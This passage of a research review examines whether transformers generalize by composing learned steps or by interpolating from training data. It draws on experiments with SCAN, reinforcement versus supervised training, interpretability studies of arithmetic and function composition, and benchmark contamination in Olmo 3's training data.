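Gray's second experiment is closer to combining skills. A transformer with about 180,000 weights received five whole numbers, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *u*. Applying one unnamed operation to *a* and *b*, and then a second to the result and *c*, gave *d*. The model had to name both operations, write out the intermediate result, and apply the second operation to that result and *u*. The seven possible operations, which included XOR, AND and shifting all the bits one place, make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained each model on 48 pairs and tested it on the remaining one.

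The models averaged 41.8% accuracy on the missing pair across all 49 choices of that pair, with a range of 9% to 73%. Kernel regression averaged 4.3%, and a nearest-neighbour method scored 0%, as will any method that copies a whole pair from a training example. On pairs that had been in training, the models scored about 90%.

The models combined familiar operations into an unfamiliar pair, but not reliably. Gray also tested a program that first worked out a table for each operation from the training problems, then tried every pair of operations. It scored between 99% and 100% on the seven pairs missing from the training data for which Gray lists its results. The training data therefore contained nearly all the information needed, but the transformers often failed to combine it. They did better when they wrote out the intermediate numbers. Without them, accuracy fell from 73% to 29% on one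 pair and from 55% to 15% on another.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar names

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does. *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to test whether transformers learn a relation or only the symbols that appeared in it. In one task, the model is given a short program such as "a=1;b=-1;print(a)" and must predict whether it prints 1 or −1. The training programs used lowercase names and the test programs used uppercase ones, so no test program could have appeared in training. The model's test error fell as the number of training programs grew from tens to thousands.

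They also proved a theorem about such tasks. A template is a pattern with blanks, and the label depends only on the template, not on the symbols that fill the blanks. "Two equal symbols" and "two different symbols" are two templates, for example. With high probability, the error on any string that fits a template, including one made of unseen symbols, is at most

*C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ),

where *n* is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowance for bad luck and *C* is a constant. The diversity ρ depends on how often the most common symbol is used. If no symbol fills a blank in more than 1% of the examples of any template, ρ is at least 100. More examples alone therefore can't bring the bound to zero, since the symbols must also become more varied.

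The theorem applies to a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last set of weights is trained. Such a network is a kernel machine, which means it predicts from a weighted sum of training labels. But the architecture fixes how it measures similarity between inputs before training, and that measure depends on whether symbols repeat. The unseen string CC is as similar to most training strings as the familiar string BB is, so it gets the same label, even if CC and BB are not especially similar to each other. The network's predictions therefore have the mathematical form of interpolation, yet it applies an abstract rule to symbols that were not in its training data.

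Whether a network can handle unseen symbols depends partly on its architecture. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks, which have no attention, fail on unseen symbols however much training data they get. Transformers have trouble when the answer is itself an unseen symbol. Those with large embeddings fail even to copy a single new symbol from input to output, and larger models do worse. Adding one adjustable number to each attention head, which lets the head pass on its input unchanged, fixes the copying problem.

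In *To See the Unseen* (2026), Lazić, Fowl and colleagues found another cause of failure when a problem contains several new names. They trained ten-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million weights on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The models wrote out each deduction before answering. The vocabulary included 100 tokens that were used as names in the test but never appeared in training. Ordinary transformers did well with familiar names but failed when even one name was new.

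During training, the embeddings of the unused tokens had become almost identical. The network uses the same list of numbers to read a token and to write it. Training makes the unused tokens less likely everywhere, which pushes their lists in similar directions, and a routine shrinking of the weights, called weight decay, also shrinks the differences between them. For the standard form of gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues proved that each step multiplies the distance between two unused tokens by at most

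1 − λη + η*r*²*p*.

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the step size, *r* limits the size of the numbers reaching the last layer, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned not to produce these tokens, *p* is close to zero and the distance shrinks at every step. If each step removes one part in 10,000, less than 1% of the distance remains after 50,000 steps. The experiments used a different optimiser, but the embeddings still became similar, even without weight decay.

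When Lazić and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed at their random starting values, the models could solve problems with names they hadn't seen in training. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if training included enough different names or the model had an added copying mechanism. Random embeddings give an unseen name no particular resemblance to any familiar one, so the models can't have succeeded by treating it like its closest neighbour. They had learned a way of making deductions that didn't depend on the names. But the test problems had a familiar structure, so the experiment provides less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of argument.

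The finding also suggests that Zhao and colleagues' transformers may have failed on letters missing from their training data partly because those letters had become hard to tell apart, rather than because of a general inability to reason away from the training data.

Large models show a weaker version of the effect. Google deliberately left 99 tokens unused in its Gemma 3 models. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings of these tokens are, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as names, and under 500 with letters or adjectives. This rarely matters in ordinary use, because even an unusual variable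 name is made of familiar tokens.

### SCAN and the case of "jump"

The best-known test of combining words is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A model reads a command such as "walk twice" and writes the actions, WALK WALK. In one version, "jump" appears in training only by itself, while the other three verbs appear in all kinds of commands. The test then uses "jump" in commands such as "jump twice". Standard neural networks, including transformers, scored close to zero, and many researchers concluded that such networks couldn't combine known words systematically.

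Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that the training data were largely responsible for this failure. They added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that followed the same grammar as the others. They discarded other examples to keep the training set from growing, and "jump" still appeared only by itself. With enough verbs, transformers became almost perfect on the original test. About 2,000 examples could be enough, compared with 13,200 in the original training set.

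With only three other verbs, a network can learn separately how each behaves, and nothing in the training data shows that "jump" belongs with them. With dozens of verbs, learning one general rule is easier. But adding verbs didn't help when most of them appeared in only one command each, and the models still struggled.

As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. Supporters of interpolation can say that "jump twice" had become a neighbour of "swim twice". But copying the neighbour's answer would give SWIM SWIM, so the model also has to put the right action in the right place. In this case the model seems to use similarity to choose the rule, which then produces the answer.

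In another experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then continued training it on the original SCAN data. It failed the test when all its weights could change, but was nearly perfect when only the embeddings and the output layer could. The model had already learned how to use a verb and only needed to learn that "jump" was one. Further training on the narrow data could destroy that ability, which may also have happened in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

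### Combining steps in a calculation

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues drew calculations as graphs, with a point for each intermediate result and arrows showing which results depend on which. They found that transformers did worse as the graphs became more complex. They concluded that transformers reduce this kind of reasoning to "linearised subgraph matching", a phrase that Gray quotes. This means that a model matches parts of a calculation to similar parts in its training data and strings them together.

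The paper had a large influence, but its conclusion is more compatible with composition than it sounds, because stringing together familiar parts is one way to compose. The disagreement is largely about how big the parts are. A model that needs to have seen long stretches of a calculation will rarely succeed on a new one, while a model that needs to have seen only the single steps can solve many new ones. A decline in accuracy with complexity is consistent with both cases, because mistakes add up in either. Gray's hidden entry is a counterexample to the strongest reading of the conclusion, since no training example showed the missing step directly.

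More recent studies examine what kind of training teaches a model to combine steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce written solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

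Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a language model can learn to combine known skills, using functions that transform strings. They first made sure that the model knew the individual functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen in training, as well as problems with more than two functions. The released data include training sets at levels 1 and 2 and a test set at level 8, where the level is apparently the number of functions in a chain. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual steps. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

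That is considerable support for the composition account, because a chain of eight unfamiliar combinations has no close match among chains of two. But some later studies found less support for it.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on SCAN and three other collections of problems, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The reinforcement-learning versions began with supervised training, then made eight attempts at each problem. One version received a reward only for an exact answer. The other also received credit for using the right parts or arranging them in the right pattern.

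Reinforcement learning did better on all four collections, often by only a few percentage points. The table gives results for two of the harder tests. In the SCAN test, the answers are longer than those in training. In the other, from a collection called CFQ, the model translates questions into database queries that combine familiar parts in new ways.

| Training | CFQ, 1 attempt | CFQ, 10 attempts | SCAN, 1 attempt | SCAN, 10 attempts |
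|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.9% | 83.3% | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Reward for exact answers | 81.6% | 83.4% | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| Reward with partial credit | 83.4% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 24.4% |

With ten attempts, the differences almost disappeared. The supervised model could already produce nearly as many of the right answers, but it often ranked a wrong one higher. Its mistakes contained more of the three-token sequences that were common in the training data. Fu and Liu conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changed which answers the model ranked highest. So the supervised model could combine the parts in these cases, but its tendency to favour familiar sequences caused some of its errors. Reinforcement learning didn't help much with the problems that were out of reach.

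Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend the range of problems a transformer can solve. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and the researchers knew everything in its original training data. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training only on the model's own successful answers helped at first but then stopped helping.

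He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied which problems to train on. Their tasks involved data structures, the arrangements that programs use to store information. In a single-step task, a model might insert a number into a list. In a multi-step task, it performs a series of insertions and deletions, each on the result of the one before. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion weights on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths of up to 30. For the multi-step tasks, length is the number of operations.

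Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but rarely on long sequences, while training on sequences improved both. Two other language models showed the same pattern on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Models given supervised training on correct worked solutions did well at the trained lengths but deteriorated sharply beyond them. Models trained with reinforcement learning deteriorated less.

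Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate over a long sequence. He and colleagues prove that the chance of failure is at most *C*ε, where ε is the error rate on single steps as they occur in training and *C* depends on how well those steps cover the situations that arise in long sequences. *C* is at least the number of steps, and it is larger if the sequences lead to situations that are rare in single-step practice. Under this bound, both the difficulty of long sequences and their unfamiliarity can cause failures, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

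### How much practice at combining a model needs

In several studies, models that had learned separate skills often could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) includes mathematics problems that require a model to use together two skills it practised separately. It reports that, after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but failed to combine them in almost all cases. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar failure with chains of small algebra problems. If supervised training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If it had included only single problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

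This second result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding, as *Select and Improve* acknowledges. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues used two-function problems for reinforcement learning, whereas *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts. If a model knows every function but passes a result on to the next function only 10% of the time, it will solve 10% of two-function problems, so eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a success. A four-function problem needs three such steps, so the model will solve only 0.1% of them, and eight attempts will almost always all fail. When that happens, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

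*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. When training began with supervised practice at combining functions, accuracy reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. When none of the functions changed the string's length, accuracy was 48% after the supervised practice and 61% after reinforcement learning.

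Practice on short combinations can also help larger models with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

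Models' need for practice at combining parts counts against the strongest version of the composition account, which holds that a model that has learned the parts can combine them at will. But it doesn't support simple blending either, because averaging the answers to two-part chains doesn't give the answer to a five-part chain. Models seem to have to learn how to pass a result from one step to the next, and once they have learned this, they can do it with other parts and in longer chains.

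### Where composition still fails

Long answers remain difficult. In Fu and Liu's SCAN test, accuracy fell for every kind of training once the answers went beyond 24 to 26 actions. A problem's structure also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They remained weaker on expressions with most of the calculation on the right, such as 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)), than on other expressions of the same depth. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to write "2 ×" before it has worked out the rest.

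Problems that split into branches are harder still. He et al. asked models to build a tree in which each result depends on two earlier ones, which the model has to go back and find. The models were almost perfect on the individual steps, but those trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero accuracy on the whole task as it grew. Accumulated errors probably can't explain this, because a model that got each step right 99% of the time would still get all of 30 steps right 74% of the time. Training on whole trees helped substantially, but accuracy still dropped steeply as the trees got larger. The same models improved only modestly on tasks that needed skills missing from their training.

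Models also have trouble combining steps without writing down the intermediate results. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to transform sentences, for example by making them passive or turning them into questions. When the model had to apply two transformations, it usually got most of the words right, but it rarely produced the exact sentence unless it was given the result of the first transformation. The study used only about 500 examples of each double transformation, so it is weak evidence about what better training could achieve.

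Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe language models as still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Their response is to leave part of the combining to ordinary software. They gave a model with 30 billion weights a system that keeps a long text in a file. The model writes a program that divides the text, sends the pieces to fresh copies of the model, and combines the answers. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system worked on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without the system improved less on those longer tasks.

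Zhang and colleagues attribute this to each request being familiar. The whole task may be far from anything in training, but each copy of the model receives a short question of a kind it can already answer. If they are right, nearness to the training data still matters for each request, and the program that the model writes combines the answers.

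## Evidence from the computations inside trained models

A model's answers are rarely enough to determine which procedure it used, because two models with similar scores can work differently. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small language models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 61% right and Qwen3.5-2B got 56%. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 44% for random wrong digits. The two models apparently use different procedures to reach nearly the same score, but those procedures can't be identified from the answers alone.

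Researchers examine the numbers inside the network in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the answer, from one layer's numbers. Ablation switches off part of the network. Patching replaces one part's activity with its activity on a different input. The logit lens applies the network's last step to an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Probes and the logit lens can show that a layer contains some information, but showing that the model uses it requires ablation or patching.

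### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using a random 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon fitted all the training sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

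The network had learned to represent each number *a* as an angle of 360° × *ka*/113 on a circle, where *k* sets how far round the circle the angle moves when *a* increases by 1. It uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Take 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 modulo 113. On the circle with *k* = 14, the number 55 is at 293.1° and 71 is at 286.7°. The two angles add up to 579.8°, which is 219.8° after a full turn, and that is where 13 is. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it adds angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

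cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so a perfect match scores 1. On the first circle, 21 is only 3.2° from 13 and scores 0.998, so one circle isn't precise enough. But on the circle with *k* = 35, 21 is almost opposite 13 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4.

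Ablation supports this explanation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

This procedure uses no stored sums. The scores measure closeness to possible answers, not to training examples. Once every number has the right angle, the network can add any pair, which is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a rule.

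Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation procedure grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, so the network contained both for much of its training. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding, which makes it sound more abrupt than it was.

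Some networks pass a random test without having learned a complete rule. When Hu and colleagues removed a whole block of sums from the training data, similar networks failed on part of that block. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different procedure for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that, in a simple network without attention, the random starting weights determine which frequencies, and therefore which circles, the network uses.

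A network can also use rotation as one part of a larger task. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer had to combine modular addition with assigning values to variables. Its internal activity was similar for problems that were written differently but required the same addition, which suggests that it reused a separate component for addition.

### Rules of thumb in ordinary arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their procedures look messier. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights on problems such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons (single units) in the middle and later layers then build up the answer. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to solve most problems.

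Most of these neurons follow a rule of thumb. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Rough rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. For example, if one neuron made results from 150 to 180 more likely, a second did the same for results that end in 8, and a third for results below 160, only 158 would get a boost from all three.

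Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. On problems the model got wrong, the neurons gave slightly weaker support to the right answer. A lack of relevant neurons didn't cause the mistakes.

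Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. The ablations are good evidence that these neurons matter. But the models process a number such as 226 as a single token, without the separate digits that column subtraction needs, and the researchers acknowledge that models which process single digits might work differently. They also drew up the list of rules themselves and counted a neuron as matching a rule if the overlap was above 60%, so a neuron could match and still be part of a more orderly procedure.

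*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports signs of such a procedure in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represent a number by its position along a line and its angles on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, for example, 47 and 87 have the same angle because they have the same last digit. The models combine the angles of two numbers to get the angles of their sum, much as the small network does.

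To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number with a formula of nine terms and patched the result into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. This had about 86% as much effect on the answer as patching in the model's own numbers. The formula worked less well for some other tasks, including integer division, so it probably doesn't capture everything about how these models represent numbers.

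### One adding procedure for numbers and months

The two descriptions may fit the same neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do much of its addition. They are 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer, but without them accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24%. Each neuron's response repeats at a regular interval. A neuron whose response repeats every 10 numbers responds the same way to sums of 14 and 24, so on its own it looks like it follows a rule of thumb about last digits. But together, the neurons that share a repeat length produce an arrow pointing at the correct angle for the sum.

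The same neurons help the model answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the twelve months as a circle when it reads them, and could move six places round that circle instead.

Patching provides the best evidence for this. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an unrelated sum, the model gave the predicted total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. It never named a month. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, the patch produced the right total 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore came from converting the total into a month.

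This is good evidence for the composition account in a model trained on ordinary text, because a model that answered by blending similar questions about months would not need the number 14. But the questions are close to the model's training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform far from it. Feucht and colleagues also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

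The ablations and patches matter because finding repeating patterns in a model is not enough to show that it calculates with them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at 10, yet a probe could read a number's last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. With the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

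### Going through the middle step or straight to the answer

To find the birth year of a film's director, a model can first recall the director and then the year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested whether models take both steps in tasks like this, written as *g*(*f*(*x*)). Here *x* is the film, *f*(*x*) is the director and *g*(*f*(*x*)) is the birth year. The 18 tasks also included translating a word's opposite into another language and adding 10 to a number before doubling it. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and no instructions.

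Models often failed to combine two facts even when they knew both. On four of the tasks, the researchers measured how often this happened, counting only questions for which a model could do every step separately. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answers directly.

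Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens on Llama 3 with 3 billion weights to look for the middle step, *f*(*x*), in questions the model had answered correctly. At each layer, they ranked all the words the model might produce and calculated a score, 1 divided by the rank of *f*(*x*). The score is 1 if *f*(*x*) is the top word and close to 0 if it is far down the list.

When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" typically appeared in the middle layers and "auténtico" later. When the question was about a film, the director did not detectably appear before the year. Tasks of the same form could also differ. For example, the model handled adding 10 and doubling differently from adding 100 and doubling. Most individual questions clearly showed one pattern or the other, with 82% having a peak score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model reached correct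 answers by both routes, and its accuracy on a task was only weakly related to the route it used.

The logit lens can miss a middle step that the network stores in some other form, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also patched the middle step's activity from one question into another. For example, they moved it from a German question about one word's opposite into a Spanish question about a different word's opposite. The original answer became much less likely and the Spanish translation of the German question's answer became more likely, so the model was using the middle step. The effects were smaller for questions where the logit lens had found no middle step.

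### How embeddings predict the route

The geometry of the embeddings largely predicted which route the model took. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift that would turn the embedding of any input into the list of numbers that stands for its answer in the last layer:

embedding of *x* + shift ≈ output list for *g*(*f*(*x*)).

They fitted the shift to 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better it worked on a task, the less sign there was of a middle step. How well the shift worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in signs of a middle step, and for 66% on average in four other models.

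The correlation is based on only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the rest, and three of the 12 involve translating opposites. With a different tool for reading the layers, the figure fell to 30%. The link is plausible, but its strength is uncertain.

A single shift that works for every example in a task is close to what the interpolation account describes, since films with similar embeddings get similar answers. This method would suit birth years well, because a film's embedding probably reflects roughly when it came out, and directors tend to be born a few decades earlier. Llama 3 also splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2", and the analysis used only the first token, so the shift had to predict just the decade. But the model gave the full year in these cases, which takes more than a rough estimate. It may have stored the link between the film and the year as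 a separate fact.

Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the two-step route to work better on unfamiliar combinations, but they didn't test this. They suggest that training determines which relations a model treats as single steps, and that the model composes two steps only when it has no good direct representation. If so, a model would use the direct route mostly on familiar material.

### Two solutions in one network

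A network can also contain more than one solution to the same task. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat."

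Kumon and Yanaka found that transformers translated 99.9% of familiar structures correctly but only 47% of new ones. They then searched the trained network for a subnetwork, a part that would do better with the other connections switched off, and found one that scored 91%. The trained network already contained most of what it needed to translate the new structures, but other parts interfered.

Next they erased information about grammar from the subnetwork's layers. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they erased everything about where phrases begin and end, but much less when they erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects. They reasoned that a fully compositional solution would need that information, so the subnetwork must also have had another way to get the answer. Accuracy after this narrower erasure changed little beyond 200 passes through the data, while the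 intact subnetwork kept improving up to 500. The network seems to have learned a shortcut early and a more grammatical solution gradually.

The evidence for a shortcut is indirect. A general rule that treats all noun phrases alike might also work without information about indirect objects. The search for the subnetwork used sentences with the new structure, so some of the improvement may come from choosing connections that happened to suit those sentences. When the phrase described the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the full network scored 0% and the best subnetwork 57%, so the subnetwork's ability was far from general.

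When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects, the full network's accuracy on the original test rose by about 40 percentage points. Most of this improvement disappeared when they erased the relevant grammar from the network, so the network had apparently come to rely more on the grammatical solution.

### Invented words and their neighbours

The strongest evidence for generalization by similarity in language comes from word endings. English adjectives in -ish almost always form nouns with -ness, as in "selfishness", and those in -able usually use -ity, as in "availability", but adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, used this difference to test GPT-J, whose training text is public. They invented 50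 adjectives for each adjective ending, such as "friquish", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in that text.

They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs trained on the same text. One derives rules from word endings and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every known adjective with its noun and chooses the ending whose stored words have the highest total similarity to the new adjective. Each program had one version that counted every word once and another that gave frequent words more weight. The table shows how often the better version of each agreed with GPT-J.

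| Ending | Invented example | Rules | Stored words |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't show which of the two explanations is right. All the words similar to "friquish" take -ness, so a rule and a comparison with stored words would both produce "friquishness".

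The irregular endings can help show whether GPT-J's choices match a rule or similarity to stored words. For "pepulative", the rule program chose -ity, because most words ending in -tive take it. The stored-word program that weighted words by frequency chose -ness, because one of the closest stored words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also chose -ness.

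Overall, though, the advantage of stored words is small. For -ive, the difference between the best versions wasn't statistically significant. Even the better program disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the irregular words, compared with about 50% expected from guessing between two endings.

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument concerns real words. GPT-J favored the correct noun more strongly when that noun was common in its training text, even for regular endings such as -ish. They argue that a rule would treat rare and common words alike, and conclude that GPT-J uses no rules here. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that had a rule and had also memorized common words would favor the correct noun more strongly for those words too. They also inferred the mechanism from GPT-J's output probabilities, without ablating or patching anything inside the model.

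Still, the study gives good evidence that similarity to stored words influences GPT-J's choices where English has no firm rule. This is a sensible way to choose, and people seem to choose similarly. When 22 English speakers judged the invented words, a stored-word program that counted each known word once matched their choices best. GPT-J and GPT-4 matched people less well on the irregular endings, apparently because very common words influenced them too much.

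### What mixed procedures mean for the debate

These studies suggest that neither composition nor interpolation describes everything transformers do. Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers to answer questions about months, while GPT-J seems to choose word endings partly by similarity. A single network can even use different methods for two questions of the same form. Evidence for either account on one task is therefore only weak evidence about other tasks.

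We also can't tell from these studies which procedure is more common, because researchers choose tasks with intermediate results they can recognise, such as a number or a director's name. Nobody knows what the intermediate results would be when a model writes a letter or summarises a report, or whether there are any.

Some procedures combine features of interpolation and composition. A neuron that makes results between 150 and 180 more likely is useful only in that range, as interpolation would suggest, but one that makes results ending in 8 more likely works equally well for 158 and 958. Together they can produce an exact answer that neither could give alone, which is a kind of composition, though nothing like column addition.

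A mixture of direct and two-step routes would also explain why accuracy often drops on inputs far from the training data without reaching zero. Near familiar examples, a model could use either route, but further away it might have only the two-step one. Gray's transformers did much worse on a withheld pair of operations than on familiar pairs. This result fits a mixture, but it also fits a single learned procedure that combines operations imperfectly.

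To separate these explanations, researchers could remove some training examples and examine the model's internal computations. They could train one model on every film's director and every director's birth year, but pair only some of the films directly with the birth year. If the director's name appeared in the middle layers mainly for the films without a direct pairing, and patching in a different director changed the year the model gave, the model would be combining the two facts when it had no direct pairing to retrieve.

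Most of this evidence also concerns models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can write the director's name before retrieving the year. It may recall each fact directly from its training data and still combine the facts in a way that doesn't appear in that data, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

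## Language models and protein models checked against their training data

Retraining a large model without some of its examples usually costs too much. A cheaper method is to take a trained model whose training data are public, measure how close each test item is to those data, and compare the model's success on near and distant items. This shows only a correlation. Distant items may also be harder, and finding a close training example doesn't prove that the model used it.

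### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Few developers of large language models publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for its Olmo 3 models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched these data for semantic duplicates, which are training items whose solution is enough to solve a test item even though the wording differs. For example, one question in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data include a program that does the same job with different names and a different method, so it shares very little text with the MBPP item.

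The researchers used a separate model to compute embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text. This covered all of the post-training data, used to train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and a random 1% of the much larger pretraining data. For each test item, they took the closest 0.1% of items in each of five data sets and had a language model judge 100 of them.

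Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But in a check against human labels, the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. With 100 candidates for each problem, even a 1% error rate would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate.

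A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which probably removed many of these errors. Even without that recheck, the errors could not explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the closest candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure of 76% is less certain because it counts problems with a duplicate anywhere among the 100 closest training items. The single closest item was a duplicate for 28% of the problems.

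Developers try to keep test questions out of training data, mostly by looking for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in one of Olmo 3's post-training sets. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

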